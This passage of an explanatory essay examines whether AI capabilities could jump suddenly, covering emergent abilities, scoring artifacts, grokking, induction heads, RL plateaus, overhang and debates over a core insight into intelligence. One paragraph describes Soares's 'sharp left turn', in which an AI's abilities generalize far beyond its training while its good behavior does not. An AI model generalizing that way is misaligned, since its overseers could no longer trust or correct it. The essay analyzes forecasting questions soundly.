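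The choice of milestones is a bigger problem than the dates. People remember recent events better than distant ones, and Modis points out that this alone could produce the crowding. If important events had always happened at a constant rate, but an event ten times as old was ten times less likely to make the list, the list would contain equal numbers of milestones from 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, and 1,000 to 10,000 years ago. Progress would seem to accelerate even though its rate had never changed. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier raised a similar doubt in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) about trends drawn through arbitrarily chosen points. In 2025 Modis partly answered his own objection, arguing that people are unlikely to forget the greatest milestones and that his forecasts rest mainly on the six since the Renaissance.

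Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, also uses the milestones to measure complexity. He assumes that they are all equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The added complexity is then

ΔC = I / ΔT

where I is the importance and ΔT the gap to the next milestone. He dates the Internet to 1995 and expected the next milestone in 2033, a gap of 38 years. When he later decided that AI had become a milestone in 2023, the gap shrank to 28 years, and the complexity added by the Internet rose by 36%, although nothing about the Internet's effects had changed. An acquaintance had once told him to include Facebook, which began in 2004. That would have more than tripled the new figure.

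The milestones haven't been a good basis for forecasts so far. An exponential curve fitted to them predicted five more between 2009 and 2021, but Modis saw none. His own S-curve predicted AI ten years too late. These errors weaken the historical chart, but Kurzweil's loop doesn't depend on it, since chip designers do use computers to design chips.

### Grading three candidates

People offer complexity, scaling laws and feedback equations as explanations of a jump, but these differ widely in causal content.

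| Candidate | Factor | Mechanism | Size of effect | Without the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Unclear until someone picks a measure | None | None | Unclear |
| Scaling law | Parameters and data | None in the formula | Given for prediction error, within the tested range | Higher error, by a stated amount |
| Feedback equation | The AI that researchers use | Better AI speeds up research | Depends on constants that someone has to estimate | Slower growth, by an amount that depends on the same constants |

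A scaling law has more causal content than most fitted curves because researchers choose the sizes of the networks they train and try to keep the method the same, which is close to an intervention. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.2, of which 0.2 comes from its limited size. With an α of 0.3, ten times as many parameters would halve that part and bring the loss down to 2.1. Researchers can therefore use the law to predict how a change in size would affect prediction error, but not its other effects.

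A feedback equation has the most to offer, since it includes a reason for growth to sustain itself. A common form is

rate of improvement = constant × (level)^p

where the level is that of the AI doing the research, and growth is faster than exponential if p is above 1. But the equation is a causal claim only if its user means that changing the level would change the rate. Take the simple case where p is 1 and the constant is 10% a year. An index of capability that starts at 100 gains 10 points in the first year, 11 in the second and 12.1 in the third, and reaches 259 after ten years. A research budget that grew by 10% a year could produce exactly the same figures without any feedback. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point with two sets of equations that fit the same data and disagree about what an intervention would do.

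Here the intervention would be to make researchers keep using the AI systems they had at the start. If feedback drove the growth, the index would gain only 10 points a year and reach 200 after ten years. If the budget drove it, the index would still reach 259. A company could try this on a small scale by restricting some of its research teams to last year's model. Those teams would have to avoid copying discoveries from colleagues with the newer model, or they would benefit from it indirectly.

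## Whether larger models gain abilities suddenly

Even without feedback from AI research, scaling could bring a surprise if a larger model had abilities that no smaller one had. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many apparent cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. A model's prediction error falls smoothly with scale, and scaling laws describe this trend over more than seven orders of magnitude. On some tasks, however, models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, at which point the score rose sharply.

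Wei and colleagues call an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. One of their examples is a test of short arithmetic problems, such as three-digit addition. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero as training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA improved sharply at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

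In another test, Word in Context, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the network design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without that change.

The size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. DeepMind's Chinchilla did well on MMLU with a quarter of the parameters of Gopher, an earlier model that used similar training compute. Some jumps come from better prompting rather than greater size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, at which models improved sharply once users prompted them to work step by step. However, Wei and colleagues found that such prompting helps only models that are already fairly large.

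### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Many tests give a point only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each of n steps right with probability p, and mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is

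P = p^n

The loss on one step is −ln p, so p rises smoothly as the loss falls. For a task with ten steps, the formula gives:

| Loss per step | Success per step | Average number of wrong steps | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.22 | 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.11 | 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The number of wrong steps falls steadily, but the last column stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. On a test of only 100 questions, the model in the top row would score exactly zero about nine times out of ten. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes aren't really independent, but this rough formula still reproduces the shape of the published jumps.

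"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. It used two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When only fully correct answers counted, the ability appeared suddenly for answers of four or five digits. The same outputs improved smoothly with model size when scored by the number of edits needed to correct each answer. Adding more test questions showed that even the smallest model performed above chance.

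The researchers then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence, and two metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed cases. One is exact match, and the other gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 49% to 51% therefore changes the score from zero to full marks. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared when the researchers scored the model's probabilities instead of only its top choice. They also produced jumps in other networks by changing the metric. Small networks that compress and reconstruct images improve smoothly with size, but they seem to gain the ability abruptly if an image counts as reconstructed only when its error is below a chosen cutoff.

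Chance may explain some cases too. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten families of models, researchers could look for a jump in nearly 90,000 combinations.

Schaeffer and colleagues leave open the possibility that language models have emergent abilities, and other scientists told Quanta Magazine that the work doesn't fully dispel the notion. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss improved while the scores were still near chance, but they couldn't use this to predict the model size at which the scores would rise. A jump in whole-task success can also matter a great deal in practice, since a nearly correct sum is of little use to an accountant. By the same formula, a model with 99% success per step has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, and a model with 99.9% has an even chance of finishing one of 693 steps. Cutting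 the error rate to a tenth therefore lets a model finish tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success, without any sudden change inside the model.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that some jumps remain even under suitable continuous measures, so scoring doesn't explain all of them. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared pretraining loss with scores on 12 tests. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval,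 and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems.

For the two exams, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the threshold remained. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used for LaMDA, did improve before the threshold, but it can do so without any gain in knowledge. The score adds up the squared errors of the model's probabilities, and lower is better. With four options, a model that knows nothing and gives each one 25% scores

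0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

A model that is confidently wrong scores worse than 0.75, so it can improve toward that score just by becoming less confident. Before the threshold, the models scored no better than 0.75.

This is good evidence that models can begin to learn a task at a particular point, but not that they improve suddenly, because scores climbed gradually after the threshold. The threshold is a level of loss, and a developer can lower loss with more data as well as more parameters. For example, Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion parameters beat the largest GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, after training on more and better-filtered text. The figure of 2.2 applies only to the text that Du and colleagues used and to how they divided it into tokens.

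Random variation between training runs can also make a gradual trend look abrupt. Training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, yet researchers usually plot only one run for each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained small transformers from hundreds of random starts. They taught the networks to add using examples with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one much better at adding the longer numbers than the other. As the networks got larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher with one run per size would probably have seen a sudden jump.

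The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so individual networks really did either learn the method or fail to learn it. Size did have one abrupt effect. Networks with a single layer never handled the longer numbers, and successful runs first appeared at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

The researchers found something similar in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models after randomizing the last layers and retraining them from 80 different starting points. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training data, the model with 0.5 billion parameters only sometimes relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions, while the model with 1.5 billion relearned consistently. The runs differed mainly in whether the model produced a valid answer, which is a much smaller achievement than knowing the subject. Nobody has repeated the experiment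 with hundreds of full training runs at the largest sizes, because it would be far too expensive.

### What happens inside a network

Researchers have also examined networks while an ability was forming. The best-known case involves *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. An *induction head* is an attention head that continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Okafor" and the text reaches "Mrs" again, the induction head finds the earlier "Mrs" and makes the word that followed it, "Okafor", more likely. It depends on another head in an earlier layer, which records at each position what the previous token was.

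*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports that induction heads form abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same period, models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Before this period, the typical probability a model gave the correct token was at most about 16% higher at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. Afterward, it was about 49% higher. The change is visible as a bump in the overall loss curve.

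To test whether the heads caused the improvement, the researchers altered the network design so that a single layer could do what normally takes two. One-layer models then showed the improvement, which they normally never do. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the benefit from earlier text. For large models, the evidence is only correlational.

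Induction heads appear suddenly during training, but they aren't limited to large models. Models of very different sizes developed them and gained about the same benefit, as long as they had more than one layer. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, traced the sudden change to three interacting subcircuits, which they identified by holding some of the network's internal signals fixed during training. This suggests a general reason for sudden gains, which is that a part may bring little visible benefit until the others work. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that in a simplified transformer, the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the input's length, so an input twice as long takes about four times as much training time.

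A slower example is *grokking*, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns to solve new ones. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 is 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest until about the 10,000th pass through the data, when its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%.

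The researchers worked out the method the network had learned. It represents each number as a position on a circle and adds by rotating, so a sum above 113 wraps around to the right place. It does this at five frequencies and combines the results. They could then measure, at any stage of training, how well the network would do with only those five frequencies and how well it would do without them.

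For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized answers. From then until about pass 9,400, the rotation method gradually took over, though accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. In the last phase, up to about pass 14,000, training removed the memorized answers and accuracy on new pairs rose suddenly. *Weight decay*, a rule that keeps shrinking the parameters during training, drove this process. The rotation method works with smaller parameters than memorization does, so weight decay pushes the network toward that method. Without weight decay or a similar rule, these networks didn't grok.

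Here a gradual change inside the network came well before the sudden jump in accuracy. But the researchers could measure the gradual change only because they had already worked out the method the network ended up using, and they couldn't predict when accuracy would jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, says such measures are still typically worked out after training has ended. It also credits the theory that memorized and general solutions compete with predicting new effects that experiments then confirmed, including "ungrokking", in which a network loses a general solution it had already learned. For this small task, researchers know which factor produces the jump, how it does so and what happens without it. They have no comparable explanation for most abilities of large models.

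### Why the overall curve is smooth

If networks learn some things suddenly, why is there no sign of this in the scaling laws? Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that the sudden gains are numerous and mostly tiny. In their model, knowledge comes in indivisible pieces called *quanta*, such as a fact or a rule for continuing a sequence of numbers. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. The model also assumes that usefulness follows a power law, with the k-th quantum helping in a share of cases proportional to 1/k^(α+1). The loss after learning n quanta is then approximately

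L = E + c / n^α

where c is a constant. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the network, and this becomes the size term of an ordinary scaling law.

If α is 1, for example, the first 10 quanta cover about 94% of all cases and the first 100 cover 99.4%. When the network learns the 101st, it goes from failing to succeeding on every case that depends on that quantum, but these are only 0.006% of all cases, far too few to be visible in the average.

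Michaud and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, the network had to tell whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a string of bits was odd or even. Networks learned each subtask fairly abruptly above some size, while the average loss followed a smooth power law.

Real language models fit the theory less neatly. In the open Pythia family, the loss on a few tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. The researchers suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because both sharp and gradual improvements are compatible with it. They say the assumption that quanta are discrete is probably their riskiest. Their automatic search for quanta found frequencies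 falling with an exponent of about 1.24, while the theory predicts 1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), which extends the model, suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel.

A rival theory doesn't rely on discrete skills. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts from the fact that a language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more concepts, with at most a few thousand numbers at a time. The representations therefore overlap, or are in *superposition*, and interfere with one another. When a network represents things as directions in a space of m dimensions, and there are far more than m directions, the average squared overlap between them is about 1/m. The loss from interference is also proportional to 1/m, so doubling the network's width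 halves that loss. Under this theory, a model represents every concept a little more clearly as it grows, so its loss can fall without it suddenly gaining any skill.

Four families of open models matched this prediction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) objects that the measurements cover only the final part of the network, which turns internal representations into tokens, and don't identify what makes the whole network's loss fall. Another theory derives scaling laws by assuming that data lie on a smooth geometric surface, but *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) notes that sequences of separate tokens have no obvious surface of this kind.

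The theories differ on whether there are hidden steps, but neither quanta nor superposition gives a reason to expect a jump in overall performance. In the quantization model, networks learn the most useful quanta first, so a large jump late in scaling would require a very useful quantum that they had somehow missed.

### Predicting when an ability will appear

Michaud and colleagues point out that if their theory is right, someone could forecast an ability from how often predicting the training text requires it. Forecasters have so far relied more on extrapolation, with mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that task performance followed a clean linear scaling trend only 39% of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

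More recent work gives more reason to think that abilities can be predicted. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that accuracy on several popular benchmarks can follow a predictable curve based directly on training compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a simple formula to extrapolate from a model's earlier results. On 66 tasks, its accuracy predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve. Because these errors are averaged over many tasks, a forecaster could do well overall and still miss an ability that appears abruptly.

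Researchers can also look for warning signs during a training run. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) presents forecasts, with error ranges, of when an ability will appear in a particular run. The method has worked in small models for abilities whose internal precursors researchers already know, but it cannot forecast an ability that nobody has thought of.

The current evidence doesn't fully support either of the original positions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), summarizing the research, concludes that carefully chosen metrics can reduce the irregularity but not eliminate it. It also notes that pretraining loss is a good guide to capability as long as the pretraining data stay the same. Companies usually change their data between model generations, which limits how much this helps them. According to the International AI Safety Report, researchers still disagree about how unpredictable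 the leaps are and can't yet tell whether the new methods will make them easier to forecast.

### Plateaus in reinforcement learning

Most of this research concerns pretraining, but sudden improvement also seems common in reinforcement learning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a long plateau with hardly any successes, followed by an abrupt rise in the success rate. The pattern appeared in two model families, on puzzles that required writing small programs and on simulations of bouncing balls.

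On a benchmark, all-or-nothing scoring changes only how a model's progress looks. It has a stronger effect in reinforcement learning, because the model learns from the score. Suppose the training program makes 64 attempts at a ten-step problem and rewards only correct final answers. If the model has a 50% chance of getting each step right, there is about a 6% chance that at least one attempt succeeds. At 80% per step, at least one success is almost certain. A model slightly too weak for the problem therefore gets almost no useful feedback, while a somewhat better one gets plenty and improves quickly, which leads to more successes and makes the visible jump a real acceleration in learning.

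*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves a version of this for tasks of increasing length. If each length is much harder than the last, training repeatedly goes through a long plateau with almost no reward, followed by a rapid rise to mastery. During each plateau, the few rewards come mostly from lucky guesses, which teach the model nothing useful.

The developer's choice of training examples can determine whether a model improves or plateaus. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a model on a graph-search problem that it initially could not solve. Several more sophisticated training methods did not help. When they added easier versions of the problem, without changing the training algorithm, the model eventually solved the hard version too.

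It is less clear whether the model gains anything new when it leaves the plateau. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes the apparent new abilities to higher success rates on single steps, which multiply as in the ten-step table. *RL Grokking Recipe* instead interprets its results as evidence that models can discover new strategies. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were practically absent early in training and present at the end. This suggests that the model gains something new, but the features grew steadily, so even a new skill may form gradually.

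### From single tasks to general capability

A sudden gain on one task doesn't imply a sudden gain in general capability. Suppose there are 1,000 equally important tasks, and a model can't do a given task at all until its training compute reaches some threshold, after which it does the task perfectly. If the thresholds are spread evenly over ten doublings of compute, each doubling adds 100 tasks, so the average score rises steadily by ten percentage points per doubling even though each ability appears suddenly. If half of the thresholds fell within the same doubling, the average would rise by 50 points in that doubling. A sudden gain in general capability therefore requires many abilities to appear at about the same level of compute, which would probably require a common cause.

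There is some evidence of clustering. The four tests that Du and colleagues found to have thresholds all had them at about the same loss. But two of the four were the same word problems in different languages, the other two were similar exams, and scores on all of them rose gradually afterward. Induction heads are a better precedent, because one mechanism improved prediction across almost any text with repeated patterns. They form within the first 1% or 2% of a large model's training, however, and in small models too, so a company that builds a larger model gets no new jump from them. The scaling laws themselves show no later break of this type as models grow. (The faster fall in pretraining loss in 2026 was a change over time, during which methods could change as well as scale.)

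None of this rules out a very general mechanism that appears only at a size nobody has tried. Du and colleagues say new thresholds are not guaranteed at larger scales, though smooth loss in the tested range doesn't exclude them. But someone who predicts a general jump from scale needs a reason to expect such a mechanism, and the jumps on individual tests don't provide one.

A sudden gain on a single task could still have wide effects if the task were AI research. A research project has many steps, so a modest improvement in AI's reliability at each step could sharply raise the share of projects it completes without help. That research would then produce models that were better at other tasks too, even if those abilities had not jumped at the same model size.

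## Whether understanding intelligence would bring a sharper jump than scaling

A general jump could also come from a discovery about how intelligence works, but researchers disagree about whether any single discovery would matter that much.

### The case for a missing insight

In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a December 2008 essay from the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky criticized five popular plans for building AI: running neural networks on a supercomputer as fast as the brain, waiting for the Internet to become intelligent, giving a program a huge number of common-sense facts, copying a brain part by part, and simulating natural selection. In his view, all five let people believe they could build intelligence without knowing how it works. He compared them to trying to build a flying machine while knowing only that birds somehow fly. Someone with a concept of lift can design a machine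 that flies without looking like a bird. He added that chemistry and life had once seemed as mysterious as intelligence, and that understanding them made the practical problems much easier.

Yudkowsky granted that people could eventually build intelligence without understanding it, by copying a brain or simulating evolution, though the second might take a computer the size of the Moon. A commenter on a later reposting of the essay objected that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that nobody understands but that outperform the alternatives. The record since 2008 supports the commenter. The first of the five plans is the closest to what happened, and Yudkowsky didn't include it among those that would eventually work.

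Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argued in 2025 that an insight into how intelligence works would bring a jump in AI capabilities. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that developers compensate for its absence with enormous amounts of compute and engineering. His main evidence is the human cortex, which has about 100 million similar units and, he believes, runs roughly the same learning algorithm throughout. People used this algorithm to learn to farm, do science and build rockets. Nobody knows how it works, so at least one powerful way of learning is still undiscovered.

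Byrnes also argues that the algorithm must be fairly simple, because the genome has to specify it along with the rest of the body. This is a loose limit, since the genome has about three billion positions with four possible letters each, or roughly 750 megabytes. The code for training a language model can take up less than one megabyte, so the genome has room for many details as well as a simple core.

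He guesses that the new kind of AI could reach human level with a thousandth of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022, and that a single gaming graphics card could run it. He estimates that once it did anything impressive, it would need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent. That would take two years at most, and a single training run might be enough.

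The period is so short partly because people would notice the progress late. Language models became useful early by imitating human text. A system that had to work everything out for itself, more like DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, would look useless for most of its development. By the time it could do intellectual work that language models can't, its developers would have solved most of the problem.

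Byrnes doesn't need AI to improve itself for this. He uses a rough formula from Bostrom:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In the feedback argument, improvement gets harder, but effort grows faster than difficulty. If effort rises tenfold and difficulty fivefold, progress becomes twice as fast. Byrnes instead expects difficulty to be low once someone finds the right approach. If it fell to a hundredth of its earlier level, the same researchers would make progress a hundred times as fast.

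### Overhang

A discovery would have a larger immediate effect if a lot of suitable hardware already existed. An *overhang* is a stock of unused resources, such as compute, that a new method can exploit all at once. Suppose a company owns 1,000 chips in year 0, and its stock grows at a steady rate to a million in year 6. Someone discovers a method that lets one chip do the work of a human researcher, which no number of chips could do before. If the discovery comes in year 0, the company starts with 1,000 AI researchers and takes six years to reach a million. If it comes in year 6, the company goes from none to a million as quickly as it can install the software.

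Efficiency alone may not produce as large a jump as this suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that compute budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold saving equals just under five years of growth in compute, which is less than the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. Byrnes expects a much larger jump because he also believes that language models will never reach superintelligence, however much compute they get. His 2025 essay states this belief without arguing for it.

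Language models have since done things that make the belief harder to hold. Byrnes expected them to remain research tools, like code editors, rather than become autonomous researchers. OpenAI's agents independently completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Completing these tasks goes beyond what a code editor does, though it doesn't amount to superintelligence.

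Byrnes had also used the Riemann hypothesis to answer people who doubted that a simple insight could stay hidden for so long. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, he pointed out, and the proof might still turn out to be elegant. Alpöge has since proved it with Claude, and Huxiu reports that the version for the proof checker Lean runs to about 17 million lines. Formal proofs spell out steps that mathematicians skip, so a much shorter explanation may exist, but for now the example doesn't support Byrnes's argument that a simple insight can stay hidden.

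A related idea is the *sharp left turn*, a phrase Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced in 2022. Soares expects that some AI system will eventually begin to generalize well far beyond its training. It could then master physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its hardest feats, much as people reached the Moon although rocketry played no part in human evolution. His main worry was that the system's good behavior wouldn't generalize as far as its abilities. Such a general skill would raise performance in many fields together, so it could be the common cause that a general jump requires. But Soares gave no measure of how close a system is to acquiring it.

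### The case for content and compute

Hanson doubted that any one insight could matter so much. He replied to Yudkowsky that some systems are "a mass of details" that people can master only by mastering the details, and that anyone who relies on future insights should ask how often they occur and how many AI would need. In *Shared AI Wins*, written a day earlier, he argued that a mind, like a cell or an economy, needs good content as well as a good structure. He counted as content both facts and anything else that helps a system direct its attention well. He thought that even babies have genetic information about which patterns to expect, and that their parents then tell them a great deal. An AI would likewise have to inherit large parts of what humanity has learned.

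Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone will find them in a reasonable time. This is fair, because a poor record of finding insights is evidence mainly about the second question.

Language models have confirmed some of what Hanson and Yudkowsky each expected and contradicted the rest. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could reach human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, but language models have come much closer this way than he expected. Their data are books, articles and code, though, so they inherit a large share of human knowledge, as he said they must. Yudkowsky was right that an AI could learn its knowledge without people entering it, but he had emphatically rejected neural networks, the method that achieved this.

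The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a more general conclusion in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but as compute became cheaper, these programs were overtaken by ones that used general methods, mainly search and learning. IBM's Deep Blue, for instance, beat the world chess champion in 1997 with a massive search through possible moves. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in methods for making discoveries rather than the discoveries people have already made.

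Sutton's argument is compatible with a coming breakthrough, though people often cite it against one. The algorithm that Byrnes has in mind would be a general way of learning, with no built-in knowledge of chess or grammar. Sutton's examples are evidence against relying on insight into particular subjects, but they are little evidence of whether a better learning algorithm exists or how much compute it would need.

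OpenAI's chief scientist describes current practice in a way that fits Sutton's lesson. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) writes that AI developers use many techniques, but mostly to harness the intelligence that comes from a simpler and less interpretable process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. The procedure can be described in a few paragraphs, but it produces networks that nobody can fully explain. In that sense, people have already found a simple core of AI without a theory of intelligence. Some researchers think this approach needs new ideas to go much further. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and predicted another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

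### Steam engines and aircraft

Engineers built steam engines long before anyone could explain what limited them. Thomas Newcomen had a working engine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824. By the 1830s, the best pumping engines in Cornwall did more than ten times as much work per bushel of coal as Newcomen's. Almost none of this improvement came from Carnot, whose book had few readers at first, but it did require some understanding of how engines wasted heat. James Watt measured the steam wasted by heating and cooling the same cylinder on every stroke, then added a separate condenser, which cut coal use by more than half.

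Carnot's work led to an exact limit on efficiency:

maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side / temperature of the hot side)

Under Carnot's theory, an engine with steam at 180°C (453 K) and a condenser at 40°C (313 K) can turn at most 31% of the heat into work. Engineers could now see that no cleverer design would get past this limit and that they needed higher temperatures. Rudolf Diesel began from Carnot's theory, and his 1897 engine was considerably more efficient than the steam engines of the time, though he had to abandon much of his original design. A theory of intelligence might be useful in the same way, but it could equally reveal that existing systems are already close to a limit.

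In powered flight, experiment and theory were mixed. The Wright brothers had the concept of lift that Yudkowsky considered essential, in the form of an equation:

lift = k × (speed)² × wing area × lift coefficient

The Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced far less lift than the lift equation predicted. They built a small wind tunnel, tested about 200 wing shapes, and found that the accepted value of the equation's constant k was about 50% too high. They used their own measurements to design the aircraft that flew in 1903. Mathematicians were only then working out why a wing produces lift, and the brothers didn't use that theory. Their equation was closer to a scaling law, since they could use it to design a larger wing without knowing why the equation worked.

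Neither airplanes nor steam engines improved suddenly when a theory arrived. The Wrights' first flight lasted 12 seconds, and it took them almost two more years to stay up for half an hour. But someone had to build a new engine to apply a new theory of heat, while a company can load a new AI algorithm onto chips it already owns. These examples are therefore weak evidence against a jump from overhang.

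### Where AI's efficiency gains came from

AI's own history is a more direct test. One widely used estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given level by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. A thousand improvements of 1% each would multiply to a factor of about 21,000, which is how progress should look if Hanson is right about details. A few large discoveries could also produce a gain that large.

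Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which happened. They trained small transformers, changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer or the way the network represents word order, and measured how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same loss. Most changes affected the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results gave a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together, including the move to the transformer, reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9.

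They then compared designs at several sizes. Before transformers, the usual language model was an *LSTM*, a network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a lower loss, it needed 29 times as much, and by extrapolation it would have needed about 77 times as much at the largest scales of 2017.

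Why would an advantage grow? Suppose that, leaving aside the part of the loss that no model can remove, the old method's loss falls in proportion to C^−α and the new method's to C^−β. Here C is compute, in multiples of the amount at which the two methods do equally well. To match the new method, the old one needs more compute by a factor of

C^(β/α − 1)

If β is 1.2 times α, the new method saves a factor of 10 when C is 100,000 and a factor of 100 when C is ten billion. The new method is worse than the old one when C is below 1.

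Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 2023 compute levels. The shares in the table are on a logarithmic scale because the savings multiply.

| Change | Compute saved at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between parameters and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

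The second row is a correction to a scaling law. A 2020 study had led developers to make models too large for the amount of data they used, and a 2022 study found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Like the transformer's advantage, this gain grows with scale. Together, the changes save a factor of about 3,360, leaving a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The remainder could come from better data, many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation. Extrapolation errors are a serious possibility because the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the result is sensitive to exactly how LSTMs scale.

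If the extrapolation is roughly right, it partly supports both sides. A few ideas produced most of the gains, as supporters of insight would expect. Yet the transformer didn't come from a theory of intelligence (its inventors were working on machine translation), and most of its benefit appeared only because companies kept buying compute. The large budgets of 2023 would have achieved far less without the transformer, which would have been only a modest improvement at 2012 budgets. There is therefore no single way to divide the credit between insight and scale, as in the earlier example of a new method that helps more at ten times the compute.

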